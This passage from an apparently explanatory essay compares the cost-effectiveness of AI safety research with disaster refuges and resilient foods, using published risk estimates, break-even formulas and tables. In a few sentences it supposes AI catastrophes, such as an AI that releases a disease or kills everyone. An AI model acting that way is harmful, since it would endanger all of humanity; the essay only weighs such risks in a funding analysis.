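| The next dollar | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |
| The average dollar of the programme | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
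| The hundred-millionth dollar | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) |

Multiplying the average inputs by hand gives a gap several times larger than these ratios, so they are only rough guides.

All four researchers have ties to work on resilient foods, although two have also published on AI safety. ALLFED, a charity that develops such foods, ran the survey. Only 8 of the 32 people it approached replied. Two of the eight were among the paper's authors, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biases the survey version towards food. Sandberg's version does not use the survey and reaches the same conclusion with less extreme inputs.

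The conclusion depends heavily on how much of the future a nuclear war would destroy. Ord put the chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century at 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from it at 0.1%, so on his figures such a war would destroy about 2% of humanity's potential. Replacing the 7% in Sandberg's version with 2% lowers the last ratio from 4 to just over 1. The next dollar would still do nearly 30 times as much good if spent on food.

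The AI assumptions used by Denkenberger and colleagues are out of date. They put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year and counted risks over a century. If advanced AI arrives in 15 years, food preparations that Sandberg expected to stay useful for 75 years would lose four-fifths of their value, because AI would by then have either destroyed humanity or found better ways to feed it. This favours AI safety, though the field's growth since 2022 favours food preparations, because an extra AI safety researcher now adds less.

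A cheap first round of planning for resilient foods therefore looks well justified, even on assumptions fairly unfavorable to it. This does not mean that resilient foods should get more money than AI safety overall. In the companion study *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues were 50–88% confident that spending about $40 million to prepare for a loss of industry would do more good than AI safety. They still thought that AI safety was more important and should receive more money in total.

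The result also doesn't carry over to a bunker, which would not keep society running as emergency food might. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* argues that, except perhaps in the case of AI, disasters that kill hundreds of millions may endanger the long-term future about as much as extinction events do, because they are much more likely and nobody can be sure that science and industry would recover. If that is right, calculations that consider only extinction leave out an advantage of spending money to keep society running.

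### Why voters have little reason to pay for a refuge

Governments decide whether to pay for safer roads by putting a price on the lives they expect to save. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and after a steep discount for delay, the benefit is $646 billion, which exceeds the cost even without counting any benefit to future generations.

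A refuge fails this test badly. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade. Even if Jebari's refuge never failed, and all 150 people inside would otherwise have died, it would save an average of 2.8 lives per decade, worth $19 million, or about 1% of its cost. Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods" because nearly all their value lies in the people who might be born after the catastrophe, who do not vote.

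They hope that voters would pay anyway, as people pay to protect wilderness they will never visit. An average of $5 a year from every American would raise $1.65 billion annually, enough to pay for Jebari's refuge in about 15 months. They cite a study in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a much better future. But the people surveyed did not have to pay for a refuge, and in the 1960s Americans showed little interest even in shelters meant for themselves.

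AI safety research will get some money without charity, because taxpayers have selfish reasons to fund it and AI companies have commercial ones. A refuge may get none, which gives private donors a modest reason to favour refuges.

### An illustrative model

The simplest way to compare the two is to ask how much AI risk a programme would have to remove to do as much good as an equally costly refuge. Let a, d and n be the risks of extinction over the next century from AI, disease and nuclear war. If a refuge averts 10% of the disease risk, 5% of the nuclear risk and nothing else, the AI programme breaks even when it averts a share

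b = (0.10d + 0.05n) / a

of the AI risk. All of these inputs are illustrative. With AI at 5%, disease at 1%, nuclear war at 0.1% and nanotechnology at 0.1%, the refuge removes 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105 percentage points of risk. The AI programme has to remove 2.1% of a 5% risk to match it. If the AI risk is only 0.4%, it has to remove about 26%.

What would that cost? In Denkenberger and colleagues' model, 500 careers come to $3 billion, and each doubling of the work averts another 3% of the AI risk. Averting a share b then costs

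$3 billion × (2^(b/3%) − 1),

leaving out the extra researchers whom each newcomer attracts. The table applies both formulas to the illustrative risks and to three of the published sets.

| Risks used | AI | Disease | Nuclear | Break-even share of AI risk | Cost of averting that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 2.1% | $1.9 billion |
| The same with low AI risk | 0.4% | 1% | 0.1% | 26% | over $1 trillion |
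| Oxford survey | 5% | 2% | 1% | 5% | $6.5 billion |
| Ord | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3.4% | $3.5 billion |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1.2% | $1.0 billion |

The second row strongly favours the refuge, but it combines a low estimate of the risk from AI with a high estimate of the risk from disease. The superforecasters gave low estimates for both. Their figures give a lower break-even share than Ord's, although Ord's estimate of the risk from AI was 26 times theirs. The ranking depends on how the risk from AI compares with the risk from disease, so general scepticism about extinction does not favour refuges.

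At a cost of $2 billion, Jebari's refuge offers almost the same value for money as AI safety research on the illustrative figures. This result depends heavily on how much each doubling of AI safety work would reduce AI risk, which Denkenberger and colleagues put at between 0.1% and 10%. At 10%, averting 2.1% of the risk would cost about $500 million. At 0.1%, it would take 21 doublings, which nobody could pay for or staff.

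The price of the refuge matters just as much. A hundred of Horn's sealed tents would cost $4.6 million in materials, or $46 million at ten times that price. In the model, spending $46 million on AI safety work reduces risk by about 0.0033 percentage points. The tents would match that reduction if they saved humanity in one in 300 of the pandemics that would otherwise end it, which should be easy to achieve provided that people already live in them.

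The calculation so far assumes that the refuge gives no protection against AI. If it also averted 5% of a 5% AI risk, its total would rise from 0.105 to 0.355 percentage points and the break-even share would rise to 7.1%, which would cost about $12 billion to achieve. Most of the refuge's value would then come from protection against AI disasters. For anyone who thinks AI is by far the largest threat, it therefore matters a great deal whether a refuge would help in one AI catastrophe in twenty or in none. The most likely case in which it would help is an AI that releases a disease and then fails, and even 5% seems a generous estimate of how many AI catastrophes would happen that way.

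### What happens after the rescue

The model assumes that a refuge's survivors are permanently safe. But if a plague comes first, their descendants will probably build AI one day and face its dangers. A 5% AI risk lowers the break-even share only from 2.1% to 2.0%, but a 50% risk, which the forum writer believes is right, halves the value of the refuge. People saved by AI safety work would also still face disease and war, but at 1.1% that risk makes almost no difference. The possibility that survivors never rebuild matters more. If only half of such groups would restore civilisation, the break-even share falls to about 1%.

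Solving alignment might also lower the other risks, as the early supporters of Friendly AI hoped. But in the model, humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe without the programme, and in those cases a safe AI could help against disease anyway. This benefit therefore counts in the programme's favour only if the programme makes trustworthy AI arrive sooner or defend people better. Suppose the programme makes an AI that removes all risk from disease, war and nanotechnology arrive one year earlier. Those risks total 1.2% over the century, so removing them a year earlier lowers the risk by 0.012 percentage points, and the break-even share falls from 2.1% to 1.9%.

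Advanced AI affects the comparison more by shortening the refuge's useful life. If AI arrives in 20 years and then either kills everyone or ends the other dangers, the refuge can protect people for only a fifth of the century. If the risks are spread evenly, the break-even share drops to 0.4%, or to 0.2% if the refuge takes ten years to open. But the risks may be uneven, since AI could help people design diseases well before anyone trusts it to stop them. If half of the century's risk from disease and war fell in the ten years when the refuge was open, the share would rise to about 1%.

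### What the next dollar would buy

Published spending figures are old, but they show that the fields started with very different amounts of funding. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year and American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019. Denkenberger and colleagues counted less than $1 million spent directly on resilient foods up to 2022, when donors had already pledged over $1 billion to AI safety. AI safety has grown since then.

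If returns are logarithmic, as Denkenberger and colleagues assume, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. A dollar added to a field after $3 billion of spending then achieves a thousandth as much as one added after $3 million. This favours the early steps towards a refuge, such as testing whether a tent's air is clean, over later ones, such as buying a tenth submarine.

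In 2022, Hadshar's colleagues asked both groups in the tournament how they would spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 new researchers. Both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first. They evidently thought AI safety was underfunded at the time, but they might not think so now.

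Protective measures also reduce one another's value. Shulman and Thornley imagine two measures against engineered disease, each of which halves the risk. If the risk starts at 1%, the first measure removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point. A refuge would usually come second. If Snyder-Beattie's respirators and early detection halved the risk of extinction from disease, the break-even share for AI safety would fall from 2.1% to 1.1%.

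In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) expects submarine refuges to take 5 to 30 years to prepare, depending on how ambitious they are, and argues that simple versions are worth more than they seem because they start protecting people earlier. He guesses that, if a catastrophe were otherwise certain, the best plan to prevent it would succeed one time in ten and the best plan to survive it one time in a hundred. On those guesses, a survival plan is better value only if it costs less than a tenth as much as a prevention plan. Extra supplies on existing submarines might cost that little, but a city on Mars would not.

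AI safety research also has a deadline, because it has to succeed before the dangerous system exists. If that system is built within five years, a student who starts training now may be too late, whereas money can pay for researchers who already have the skills.

Someone choosing a career should also consider their skills. By Denkenberger and colleagues' figures, one more AI safety researcher lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 100,000 over a career. If disease poses a 1% risk of extinction, an engineer who understands air filters would do as much by reducing that risk by a thousandth of its size. For someone with no talent for machine learning, the engineering work may well be easier.
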